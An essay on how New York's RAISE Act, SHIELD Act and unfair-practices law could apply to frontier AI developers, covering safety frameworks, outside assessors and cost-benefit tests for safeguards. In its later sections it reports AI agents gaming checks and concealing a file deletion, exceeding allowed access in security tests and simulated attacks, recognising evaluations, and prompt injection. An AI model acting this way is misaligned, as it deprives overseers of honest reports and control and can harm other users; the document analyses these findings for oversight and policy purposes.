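A developer can be penalized for breaking an ambitious framework but not for following a modest one, so its lawyers have a reason to remove promises. The requirement for detail may stop them from making a promise vague, but they can still weaken it, for example by replacing monthly tests by outsiders with yearly tests by employees.

Data security law creates less of this incentive. Illuminate's contracts made the state's case easier, but the company would have had a legal duty to protect student data even if it had promised nothing.

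Anthropic made a change of this kind in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). A unilateral commitment binds a company whatever its competitors do. If a developer's framework under the RAISE Act contained one and the developer carried on past the point where it had promised to stop, the Attorney General could seek a penalty. If the developer had already removed the commitment, carrying on would not break a promise.

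For a material change like that, the Act requires the developer to publish the modified framework and a justification within thirty days. Nobody has to approve the justification, and the Act sets no standard for how convincing it must be. But the justification would normally be a statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk, so a developer that gave a false reason could face a penalty for misleading the public.

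The thirty days create another problem because the Act doesn't specify when a change takes effect. A developer could weaken its framework on Monday, release a model on Tuesday that the old version would have blocked, and publish the change four weeks later. The Attorney General could argue that the developer had to comply with the framework still on its website. That seems the better interpretation, since the public otherwise wouldn't know which promises were in force, but a court would have to decide.

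New York's law probably had little to do with Anthropic's decision, because it was not in force at the time. California's law was in force, and it requires the same frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But Anthropic could have had many reasons for its decision other than legal risk.

Developers also have reasons to keep their promises ambitious. The major ones published frameworks before any law required it, as the legislature's findings acknowledge, and the organisers of the statement that The Next Web covered criticised Anthropic for the commitments it dropped. The low penalties make it cheap to break a promise, but they also give a company less reason to delete it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of that revenue.

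### What DFS could add

Section 1429 authorises DIGIT to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". Alston & Bird, a law firm, said DFS's task includes "setting standards for frontier AI model safety", which would cover the adequacy of safety protocols. Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, calls the rulemaking power broad and notes that California's law has no equivalent.

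But most of the provisions that DIGIT would implement concern documents and reports, as do the further requirements it may consider under section 1429, such as sending frameworks to the office or providing information after an incident. A rule that required filters to stop 99 percent of dangerous requests would come close to restoring the duty that lawmakers removed, and a developer would have good grounds to challenge it. Even if a court upheld the rule, breaking it would not clearly fall under any of the four grounds in section 1427.

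DIGIT would have a stronger legal basis for requiring developers to name their tests, state the pass marks and explain why they consider their mitigations adequate. Leaving out the explanation would make a developer's published document non-compliant, while including it would create a claim about adequacy that the Attorney General could test under the rule on misleading statements. A disclosure requirement could therefore restore part of what the amendments removed.

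DIGIT seems to have spent most of 2026 getting started. In September it got its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, and Hochul said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). DIGIT opened its registration portal for large developers on November 10 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Neither account mentions a rule on the quality of safeguards.

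DIGIT's own penalties cover only registration. Under section 1428, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), it can charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, plus any unpaid fees. A stronger duty could also come from the legislature. Hochul has said that AI regulation will be a key topic in her next annual address to lawmakers (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*).

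### Unfair practices under section 349

A developer that fully follows its framework can still be sued under another law, because section 1424 of the RAISE Act adds the Act's duties to all others and preserves existing rights and remedies. The SHIELD Act is more lenient, since a business can meet its safeguards standard by complying with certain other regimes.

Section 349, which now bans unfair practices, is the most promising of these other laws. Its test is nearly the same as the federal one from the Wyndham case. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Only the Attorney General can bring an unfairness claim, as Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026) explains, and private lawsuits still require deception.

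The test uses the federal meaning of "substantial injury", but section 349, as published by the New York State Senate, also counts injury to people other than consumers. The Attorney General also no longer has to show that the practice was aimed at consumers. Both changes matter for AI because the victims of misuse have often never dealt with the developer. The office can also sue out-of-state companies that do business in New York.

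Suppose a developer releases a model with no effective filter against requests for ransomware, and criminals use it to shut down several hospitals. The injury would be substantial. The developer would blame the criminals and argue that they could have used another tool. But hackers also did the immediate damage in the Wyndham case, and the Third Circuit still let the FTC's unfairness claim proceed. The developer might also argue that hospitals with better backups would have avoided the harm, but it would be harder to argue that patients could have avoided it.

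The comparison with benefits depends heavily on how the office defines the practice. If the practice is releasing the model, the developer can count all the model's benefits to millions of people, and it will probably win. If the practice is releasing the model without the filter, the developer can count only the much smaller benefits of saving the money needed to build the filter and answering the legitimate requests it would have wrongly blocked. The narrower definition is fairer because the Attorney General would be objecting to the missing filter, not to the model. It also makes the court decide whether the mitigation was adequate, which the RAISE Act no longer does.

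Section 349 applies to unfair practices whether or not another state law also covers them, and section 1424 confirms that the RAISE Act does not affect such laws. These provisions give the Attorney General a good answer to a developer who objects that lawmakers deliberately removed a safeguards duty for AI and can't have meant a general consumer law to restore it.

Section 349 also allows injunctions, which section 1427 doesn't mention. The Attorney General might be able to use section 63(12) of the Executive Law to obtain an injunction for repeated breaches of the RAISE Act itself. The developer's objection would be stronger in that case, because the June 2025 version of the Act expressly provided for injunctions and lawmakers removed that provision.

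As the D-Link case suggests, the word "likely" is the main obstacle to using section 349 before anyone gets hurt. The Attorney General could probably show that harm is likely from the kinds of fraud or hacking that already happen often. Showing this would be much harder for a catastrophe that has never happened and that experts consider improbable.

### AI companies and the SHIELD Act itself

The SHIELD Act has no exception for AI companies. A chatbot provider that stores New Yorkers' email addresses with their passwords must protect them with reasonable safeguards, just as Wegmans had to. The same applies to stored conversations in which users have typed their Social Security numbers or uploaded a driver's license. The Attorney General could ask whether staff accounts that can open those conversations use multi-factor authentication, how long the company keeps old chats, and whether it knows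 where all the copies are.

In some products, this duty also covers how the model behaves. Many AI agents can read a user's email and files. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or message to make an agent that reads it send private data elsewhere. Section 899-bb's examples of reasonable safeguards include assessing risks in software design and regularly testing important controls. If a company gives an agent access to private information the company holds without testing for prompt injection, the Attorney General could bring a fairly ordinary SHIELD Act case against it.

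The Act doesn't cover most catastrophic risks. Advice on making a biological weapon contains no private information, and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, usually don't either. Stealing only the weights would therefore probably not expose anything that section 899-bb protects. It is less clear how the Act applies to a model that has memorised Social Security numbers from its training data and can repeat them, because a court would have to decide whether the model itself counts as computerized data containing those numbers.

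Strong logins, good monitoring and quick removal of former employees' access protect both user data and model weights if a company keeps them on the same network. A settlement over leaked chats could therefore also improve the security of the weights. Penalties could also be larger than under the RAISE Act. If a court counted violations per person, a SHIELD Act case involving 200 New Yorkers would reach $1 million, the RAISE Act's maximum for a first violation.

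### The threat of federal preemption

Federal law could remove some of these powers. President Trump's December 2025 executive order announced a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers New York's and California's laws possible "prime targets". An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress. StateScoop therefore overstates the order's effect when it describes it as banning states from enforcing their AI laws.

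StateScoop's November 2026 report mentions no lawsuit against the RAISE Act. It also describes the Great American AI Act, then a discussion draft, which would override state AI laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three other major proposals in Congress. None had become law by December 4, and none would override stronger state laws.

A federal law aimed at state rules on AI development would threaten the RAISE Act more than the SHIELD Act or section 349, which apply to businesses of every kind. But section 349 gives a company a complete defence if the practice is subject to federal rules and complies with them. If a federal agency adopted a lenient safety rule for AI models, a developer that followed it could defeat New York's unfairness claim over the same practice, even if Congress had left state law untouched.

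## Comparing AI safety programs with recognised practice

A judge deciding whether a frontier developer's mitigations were adequate would need something to compare them with. In the data security cases, the Attorney General compared a company's safeguards with the statute's list of examples, the company's own practices elsewhere, and what specialists broadly agreed on. All three comparisons are possible for AI, but AI safety specialists agree on much less than data security specialists do.

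### The SHIELD Act's program beside a frontier AI framework

The RAISE Act lists ten topics that a frontier AI framework must cover (New York State Senate, 2026). Most elements of a SHIELD Act data security program have a counterpart among them.

| Data security program | Nearest item in a frontier AI framework | Match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put someone in charge | Internal governance to make sure the company carries out the framework | Partial: the developer need not name anyone |
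| Identify foreseeable risks | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities; risks from the developer's internal use | Good |
| Assess whether safeguards are sufficient | Review of the adequacy of mitigations before release or extensive internal use | Good |
| Train and manage staff | None | No good match |
| Choose capable contractors and bind them by contract | None | No good match |
| Regularly test key controls | Third-party assessment of how well mitigations work | Partial: no schedule |
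| Adjust the program | Criteria for updating the framework, with a review at least once a year | Good |

The missing items matter because people have to run the tests and respond to the alerts. At Perry Johnson, security software logged the hackers' activity, but nobody had set it up to alert the staff. An AI developer with an excellent monitoring system could make the same mistake.

Contractors raise a similar problem. A developer may rent its data centers, hire a company to review flagged conversations, or sell its model through another company's cloud service. The framework must cover theft of model weights by outsiders, but the developer need not specify in it which company monitors for misuse on a partner's platform. BCHP and XTIUM had left a similar division of responsibility unclear.

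The RAISE Act requires each large frontier developer to register three contacts for official inquiries. These contacts may have no say over releases, so registering them is a poor substitute for putting someone in charge of safety.

The AI law goes further than the SHIELD Act on outside checks. Section 899-bb does not mention third-party assessment, and New York had to add it to individual settlements. A frontier AI framework must describe how the developer uses third parties, and the transparency report for each new model must summarise how far they were involved.

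### AI counterparts of four inferences

EyeMed used MFA on its VPN but not on its mailbox. An AI developer might likewise monitor the agents its customers run but not those its own employees run. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise inside the company, often long before release, for example if a misaligned model tampers with its successor. Internal agents may also have access to source code and training systems that customers cannot reach, so they arguably need at least as much monitoring.

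The comparison is weaker for a filter that blocks questions about pathogens. Testers need the unfiltered model to find out what it can do, and the developer knows who they are. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving biosafety and cybersecurity testers models with and without mitigations. An investigator would therefore have to show that the unprotected use was about as dangerous as the protected one, as the Attorney General had to do for EyeMed's mailbox.

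The nearest AI equivalent to Wegmans' outdated SHA-1 hashes is probably a safety test whose questions have leaked into the training data. A model can learn to behave well on those questions without behaving well in general. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by an AI security company, keeps its questions private for this reason. A developer that knew about a leak would have little excuse for relying on the test in a release decision.

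Testing only the finished model is a less certain example of an obsolete practice. Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. But customers use the finished model, so testing it is still necessary. Apollo also provides the kind of embedded evaluation it recommends, and its opinion alone doesn't make the older practice obsolete.

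Known gaps are easier to document. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system for internal agents and found vulnerabilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its production system, but METR has not verified this. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. If a developer left such a gap open for a year and an agent then exploited it, the assessor's report would prove what the company knew and when, like BCHP's audit.

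Some known gaps cannot be fully closed, however. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest for people trying to get around models' safeguards, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% against the least resistant. Even at 0.3%, about three in a thousand attempts would be expected to succeed. BCHP could have encrypted its archive with ordinary tools, but AI developers have no filter that never fails. It is fairer to judge a developer by what it did about the remaining risk, such as suspending the accounts of users who keep trying.

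EyeMed and Wegmans had kept too few logs to establish what outsiders had seen. A developer that deletes its test transcripts could similarly be unable to check whether a model had passed without cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a model that cheats may appear to have an ability it lacks.

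Keeping such transcripts is feasible. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement that lets Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, read a large number of them from OpenAI's past training and evaluation runs. Keeping customers' conversations is more difficult. The Attorney General faulted EyeMed for keeping old emails full of personal information, so a developer that stored every chat forever to prove that its filters worked could violate the SHIELD Act.

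### What could serve as the benchmark

The RAISE Act requires a framework to describe how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry consensus best practices", but it does not name any.

The best candidate for recognised practice is the safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories to this chapter commit to writing a safety framework, assessing a list of severe risks, using independent outside evaluators in most cases, protecting model weights and reporting serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

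A developer's signature on the code would help New York in the same way that EyeMed's VPN did. If the developer had one model independently evaluated for Europe but skipped this for a similar model sold only in the United States, it could hardly call independent evaluation impractical. But the code lets each developer define how much risk is acceptable, so it is good evidence that a developer has missed a step but does little to show that a filter is too weak.

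The general standards are harder to apply. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework organises the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published the same year, describes an AI management system that an outside auditor can certify. Both are meant for almost any organisation that builds or uses AI, and neither sets a pass mark for a test about biological weapons. A certificate would show that a developer has a process for reviewing its mitigations, but that process might involve only three executives and a test of fifty easy questions.

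Companies' published frameworks are more specific, and METR compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, updated in December 2025. The frameworks typically include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of model weights, mitigations for released models, and conditions for halting a release. The comparison could show a judge that a precaution is common, but it covers promises, which companies can withdraw, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

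Other reviews look at what companies disclose. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI zero for explaining how it acquired its training data. This helps judge openness, but a developer could get full marks for candidly describing a bad filter. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) consists of companies' own answers. OpenAI answered that outside organisations, including METR and Apollo, had tested its o3 model, and that assessors had received early versions as well as the final candidates. An investigator could check such a statement against the company's records.

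By late 2026 the leading developers broadly agreed on the outline of a safety program. They published frameworks, tested models for biological, chemical and cyber dangers before release, and gave at least some outsiders access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Developers had not agreed on how much outsiders may see, how closely to control internal use, or what test result should stop a release.

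A regulator could therefore show fairly easily that a large developer with no outside testing was behind its peers. It would find it much harder to show that a filter was inadequate because attackers beat it 4% of the time. In Gray Swan's November test of safeguards against chemical misuse, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. No recognised standard specifies which of those rates is good enough. The findings against EyeMed over its passwords similarly left it unclear whether ten characters would be enough.

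### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan launched its tracker on December 1, 2026, with 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on a task by cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

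The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, it ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

Averages like these can hide how unevenly a model cheats across scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario, and never in the others, would score 0.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score can't come from a few odd scenarios. It must have cheated in at least 16, because a model that always cheated in 15 and never in the others would score only 60%.

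A regulator could reasonably infer that much lower cheating rates were achievable in late 2026, and could use that against a developer who claimed that cheating was an unavoidable side effect of training. The regulator could also compare Flash with another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0% of runs. Google could answer that Flash is an older and different kind of model, but it would then have to explain why it still offered Flash for the same work. Publication also gives every developer on the list notice of its result, so a company that did nothing for a year would be in a worse position than it was on December 1.

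A regulator should give little weight to small differences in score, such as the gap between Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

The ranking also changes with the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection through hidden instructions. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The two results don't contradict each other, because AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such activity and tested an earlier release than the one at the top of Gray Swan's list. But they show why a regulator can't treat a low cheating rate as proof that a model is safe in general.

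The rates also cannot show that a developer broke New York law. Deleting a colleague's file is far from a catastrophic risk, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. The score measures only how the model behaves, while a company that deploys the model may limit what it can delete or require a person to approve risky steps.

In court, a developer would challenge the measurement. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that detecting reward hacking usually depends on human inspection or AI judges, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants known loopholes in the tasks so that software can automatically record when an agent uses one. The developer would also want to see Gray Swan's private questions, which a judge might allow under a confidentiality order.

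A regulator would also ask about conflicts of interest. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of the board's safety committee, and OpenAI's model came first in the tests. Because of these ties, the regulator should have someone else repeat the tests before relying on them, though the ties don't suggest that the results are wrong.

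### When a whole industry may be careless

Comparing companies with each other works poorly if every developer takes too little care, because each can then point to the others and call its own practice normal.

The Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, dealt with this in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank one barge from each tow. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. Other tugs had heard the weather reports and taken shelter. Most tug companies did not yet supply radios, and the owners argued that they had only followed industry custom.

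Judge Learned Hand rejected that argument. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but added that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He wrote that courts must ultimately decide what is required. Suitable radios were cheap and reasonably reliable, and some tugs already carried them. Hand therefore didn't have to invent a precaution to conclude that the owners of those tugs were right and the others were too slow.

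Many AI cases could look like that, with some developers taking a precaution and others not. If several companies monitor all of their internal agents, a judge could find that the rest should too, even if most companies don't. The tracker gives weaker support for such a finding. A tug owner could buy a radio in a shop, but xAI, whose Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, can't buy OpenAI's training methods. xAI could more easily restrict what Grok can delete.

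A precaution that nobody takes is harder to judge. Hand thought that some precautions were so imperative that universal neglect would be no excuse. But a judge would still need evidence that the precaution works, and there will be little evidence if no developer has tried it.

*The T.J. Hooper* was a maritime negligence case, and it doesn't bind a New York judge interpreting section 349 or the RAISE Act. Its reasoning would fit an unfairness claim reasonably well. It is less useful for applying the RAISE Act's framework requirement, because a developer that accurately describes following a lax industry consensus has probably provided the description the Act requires.

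### Outside assessors and court-ready audits

The evidence for such cases may increasingly come from outsiders working inside the companies. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto their conclusions.

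METR had been working at Anthropic since August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Over eleven weeks, its staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though Bot Mutiny reports that they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Access of this kind can reveal differences between what a company publishes and what it believes. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement may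 well have been accurate. But the public version sounded more certain, and an investigator applying the RAISE Act's rule on misleading statements would want to read both.

The public still sees only part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic explained that it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about this.

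OpenAI announced its own arrangements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16, with four assessors:

- Apollo Research has six people working inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to subvert their own controls or their successors'.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
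- Transluce has six weeks, from early December, to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and reward hacking.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

The terms improve on OpenAI's earlier contracts. According to excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025, those contracts required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. Transluce now has editorial control, although OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce can also report publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused, but it still can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is where Apollo expects some of the worst risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that Transluce has less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam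 Altman, pledged in September, and Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Gyges (2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*) objects that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants because its staff have social ties to AI companies. One member of METR's team at Anthropic was offered a job there during talks that METR disclosed, and declined. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, whereas EyeMed and Illuminate had to hire their own auditors, so METR looks rather more financially independent than the auditors in New York's cases.

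Gyges's other, more serious objection is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has there. By contrast, Illuminate can't cancel its yearly audits or drop an awkward part of them without breaking its settlement, and the state is entitled to the reports. The AI assessors' agreements are with the developers, and Transluce's unredacted findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, not to any government.

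An audit also needs to answer a definite question if a court is to use it. EyeMed's outside assessor had to check each requirement of the multistate settlement. Apollo Research's work comes closest to this, because it will examine specific claims, such as the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this approach and draws on auditing in other high-stakes industries. Broader assessments may produce answers of little use to a court. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A finding like that may not be enough, because the Attorney General would normally have to show that a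 breach was more likely than not.

The redactions should be less of an obstacle for the state than for the public. The Attorney General could subpoena the developer's internal records and the assessor's unredacted report, and call the assessor as a witness. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts allowed assessors to disclose information when required by law or a court order, if they tried to keep the disclosure limited and confidential.

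## Weighing the cost of a safeguard against a rare catastrophe

In *The T.J. Hooper*, radios were so cheap that Judge Hand hardly had to weigh their cost. Some AI mitigations are expensive or make a model much less useful, so a judge needs a way to decide when they are worth those drawbacks. The best-known method comes from another barge case that Hand decided fifteen years later.

### From a sunken barge to data security

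On January 4, 1944, a tug's crew was moving barges in New York Harbor when a group of six broke loose from a pier. One of them, the Anna C, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the attendant had gone ashore the evening before. The Anna C sank with its cargo of flour.

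The attendant's absence raised the question of whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, Hand (1947) reviewed a century of similar cases and found no general rule. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L.

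Hand put no numbers into his formula. He noted that the harbor was full of wartime traffic and that crews were constantly shifting barges, which made an accident fairly likely. As for the burden of keeping someone aboard, he wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He decided only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

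The Sedona Conference, a nonprofit legal research institute, adapted the formula for data security. Under the Sedona Conference's *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021), a company's safeguards are unreasonable if a further or different control would have satisfied this inequality:

B₂ − B₁ < (P × H)₁ − (P × H)₂

B is the burden of the safeguards, P is the probability of harm, and H is the size of the harm. Subscript 1 refers to the safeguards the company had when it allegedly fell short, and subscript 2 refers to those it would have had with the other control. The left side is the added burden of the control, and the right side is the expected harm it removes.

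The burden of a safeguard includes its purchase price, staff time, interruptions to the business, lost usefulness and any new risks it creates. Encrypting the traffic between two computers, for example, protects the data but can also hide an attack. The test applies whether or not a breach has occurred, and both sides of the inequality count the effects on everyone, including the public, but only for risks that the company knew about or could reasonably have known about at the time.

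The Sedona test is a proposal, and section 899-bb contains no formula. A judge would be more likely to need a formula for an unfairness claim under section 349, because in the Wyndham case the Third Circuit read the similar federal test to include the probability and expected size of the harm.

### A breach and a catastrophe

Suppose, for illustration, that a data breach would cause $10 million of harm and that MFA would cut its yearly probability from 5% to 1%. MFA would then reduce the expected harm from $500,000 to $100,000 a year, saving $400,000. If it costs $20,000 a year, the company ought to have it.

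That conclusion would hold even if the figures were far off. MFA would still pay for itself if it cut the probability by just over 0.2 percentage points, about a twentieth of the assumed effect. It would also be worthwhile even if employees locked out of their accounts lost $300,000 worth of working time a year. Margins like this help explain why the Attorney General could fault EyeMed's missing MFA in a few sentences.

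The formula applies to each additional control separately. If another $20,000 control would reduce the remaining probability from 1% to 0.9%, it would lower the expected loss by only $10,000 a year, and the company could reasonably do without it.

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cause $1 billion of harm, roughly the RAISE Act's threshold for property damage, and a misuse filter would cut its yearly probability from 0.2% to 0.1%. The expected harm would fall from $2 million to $1 million a year, so the filter would be worth up to $1 million a year.

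These probabilities are also only illustrative, but here the conclusion depends heavily on them:

| Yearly probability without the filter | Yearly probability with the filter | Most the filter is worth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.002% | 0.001% | $10,000 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | $1 million |
| 2% | 1% | $10 million |

The filter halves the risk in every row. Even if testers proved this, the amount worth spending on it could still vary a thousandfold, because that amount depends on how likely the catastrophe would be without the filter. At $600,000 a year, the filter would cost far less than it is worth at the highest probability and sixty times what it is worth at the lowest.

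The size of the harm is uncertain too. If the catastrophe would cause $100 billion in damage, even the lowest probability would justify spending $1 million a year. The court would also have to put a dollar value on deaths and injuries, and on the legitimate biology questions the filter would wrongly block.

A judge who heard from three experts, one for each row, and found them equally credible might average their answers. The average would be about $3.7 million a year, and nine-tenths of it would come from the expert who gave the highest probability. A filter costing $2 million a year would then pass the test, although two of the three experts would consider it a waste of money.

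The developer would argue that the state must show a violation is more likely than not, and that most of the experts support the developer. The state could answer that P already expresses uncertainty, and that a one-in-three chance of facing a 2% yearly risk is a serious risk. The state's argument seems better, because a company deciding whether to buy the filter shouldn't ignore an expert just because most of the others disagree. But it makes the case depend on how much weight the most worried expert deserves.

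### Estimating the probability

The Sedona Conference anticipated the cynical objection that a court will choose whatever probability produces the result it wants. It answered that security specialists have long experience estimating likelihood, and it pointed to published methods from NIST and others.

Breaches are common enough to provide data for such methods. Suppose the yearly probability of a breach is 5% without MFA and 1% with it. In two groups of 1,000 similar companies, that would mean about 50 breaches a year without MFA and about 10 with it, a difference a researcher could see within a year.

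Real data is harder to interpret. The 1,876 incidents that companies reported to New York in 2022 don't show how many similar companies avoided a breach. Companies that use MFA may also be more careful in other ways, which would make MFA look more effective than it is. But these are ordinary statistical problems, and the conclusion in the MFA example would hold even if the estimates were well off.

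There are almost no AI catastrophes from which to estimate a probability. Suppose ten developers each operate for three years without one. If the yearly probability for each developer were 0.002%, the chance of this record would be 99.9%. At 0.2% it would be 94%, and at 2% about 55%. The record would therefore provide almost no evidence for choosing between 0.002% and 0.2%, and only weak evidence against 2%.

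Ruling out a yearly probability of 0.2% with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 150 years for ten developers. Even that calculation assumes the risk stays the same from year to year, which is hard to believe when developers keep releasing more capable models.

Smaller incidents are more common and can provide some evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Developers can count incidents like these, but someone still has to estimate how many would grow into a catastrophe. Similarly, tests of a filter can measure how often it fails, but not how often a capable criminal will get past it and carry out an attack.

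The Sedona Conference's commentary takes no position on whether or how a judge should apply its test without quantitative information. It also notes that Hand later acknowledged the formula's "inherent uncertainties". In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), he still thought the formula could help identify which factor would decide a case. In many AI cases that factor will be P, the probability of harm.

When neither side can prove a probability, the side with the burden of proof tends to lose. Under the Sedona test, a company that lacks a control customary in its industry must justify the omission, for example by showing that it uses an equally effective alternative. That could help a regulator where AI developers already follow a common practice.

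### Models that recognise a test

Without a record of past catastrophes, a developer has to rely largely on tests to estimate what its model might do. Alignment evaluations test whether a model follows its intended goals. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model acts as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company, and the testers look for attempts to sabotage safety research. The results are hard to interpret if the model suspects that the company isn't real.

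On December 2, 2026, the UK's AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a summary of its tests of unreleased models. In 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 also reported this figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

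The 96% figure doesn't show that suspicion changed Mythos 5.2's behavior, because a model can consider the possibility of a test, dismiss it and carry on as before. Anthropic's own audit is more relevant because it looked for signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

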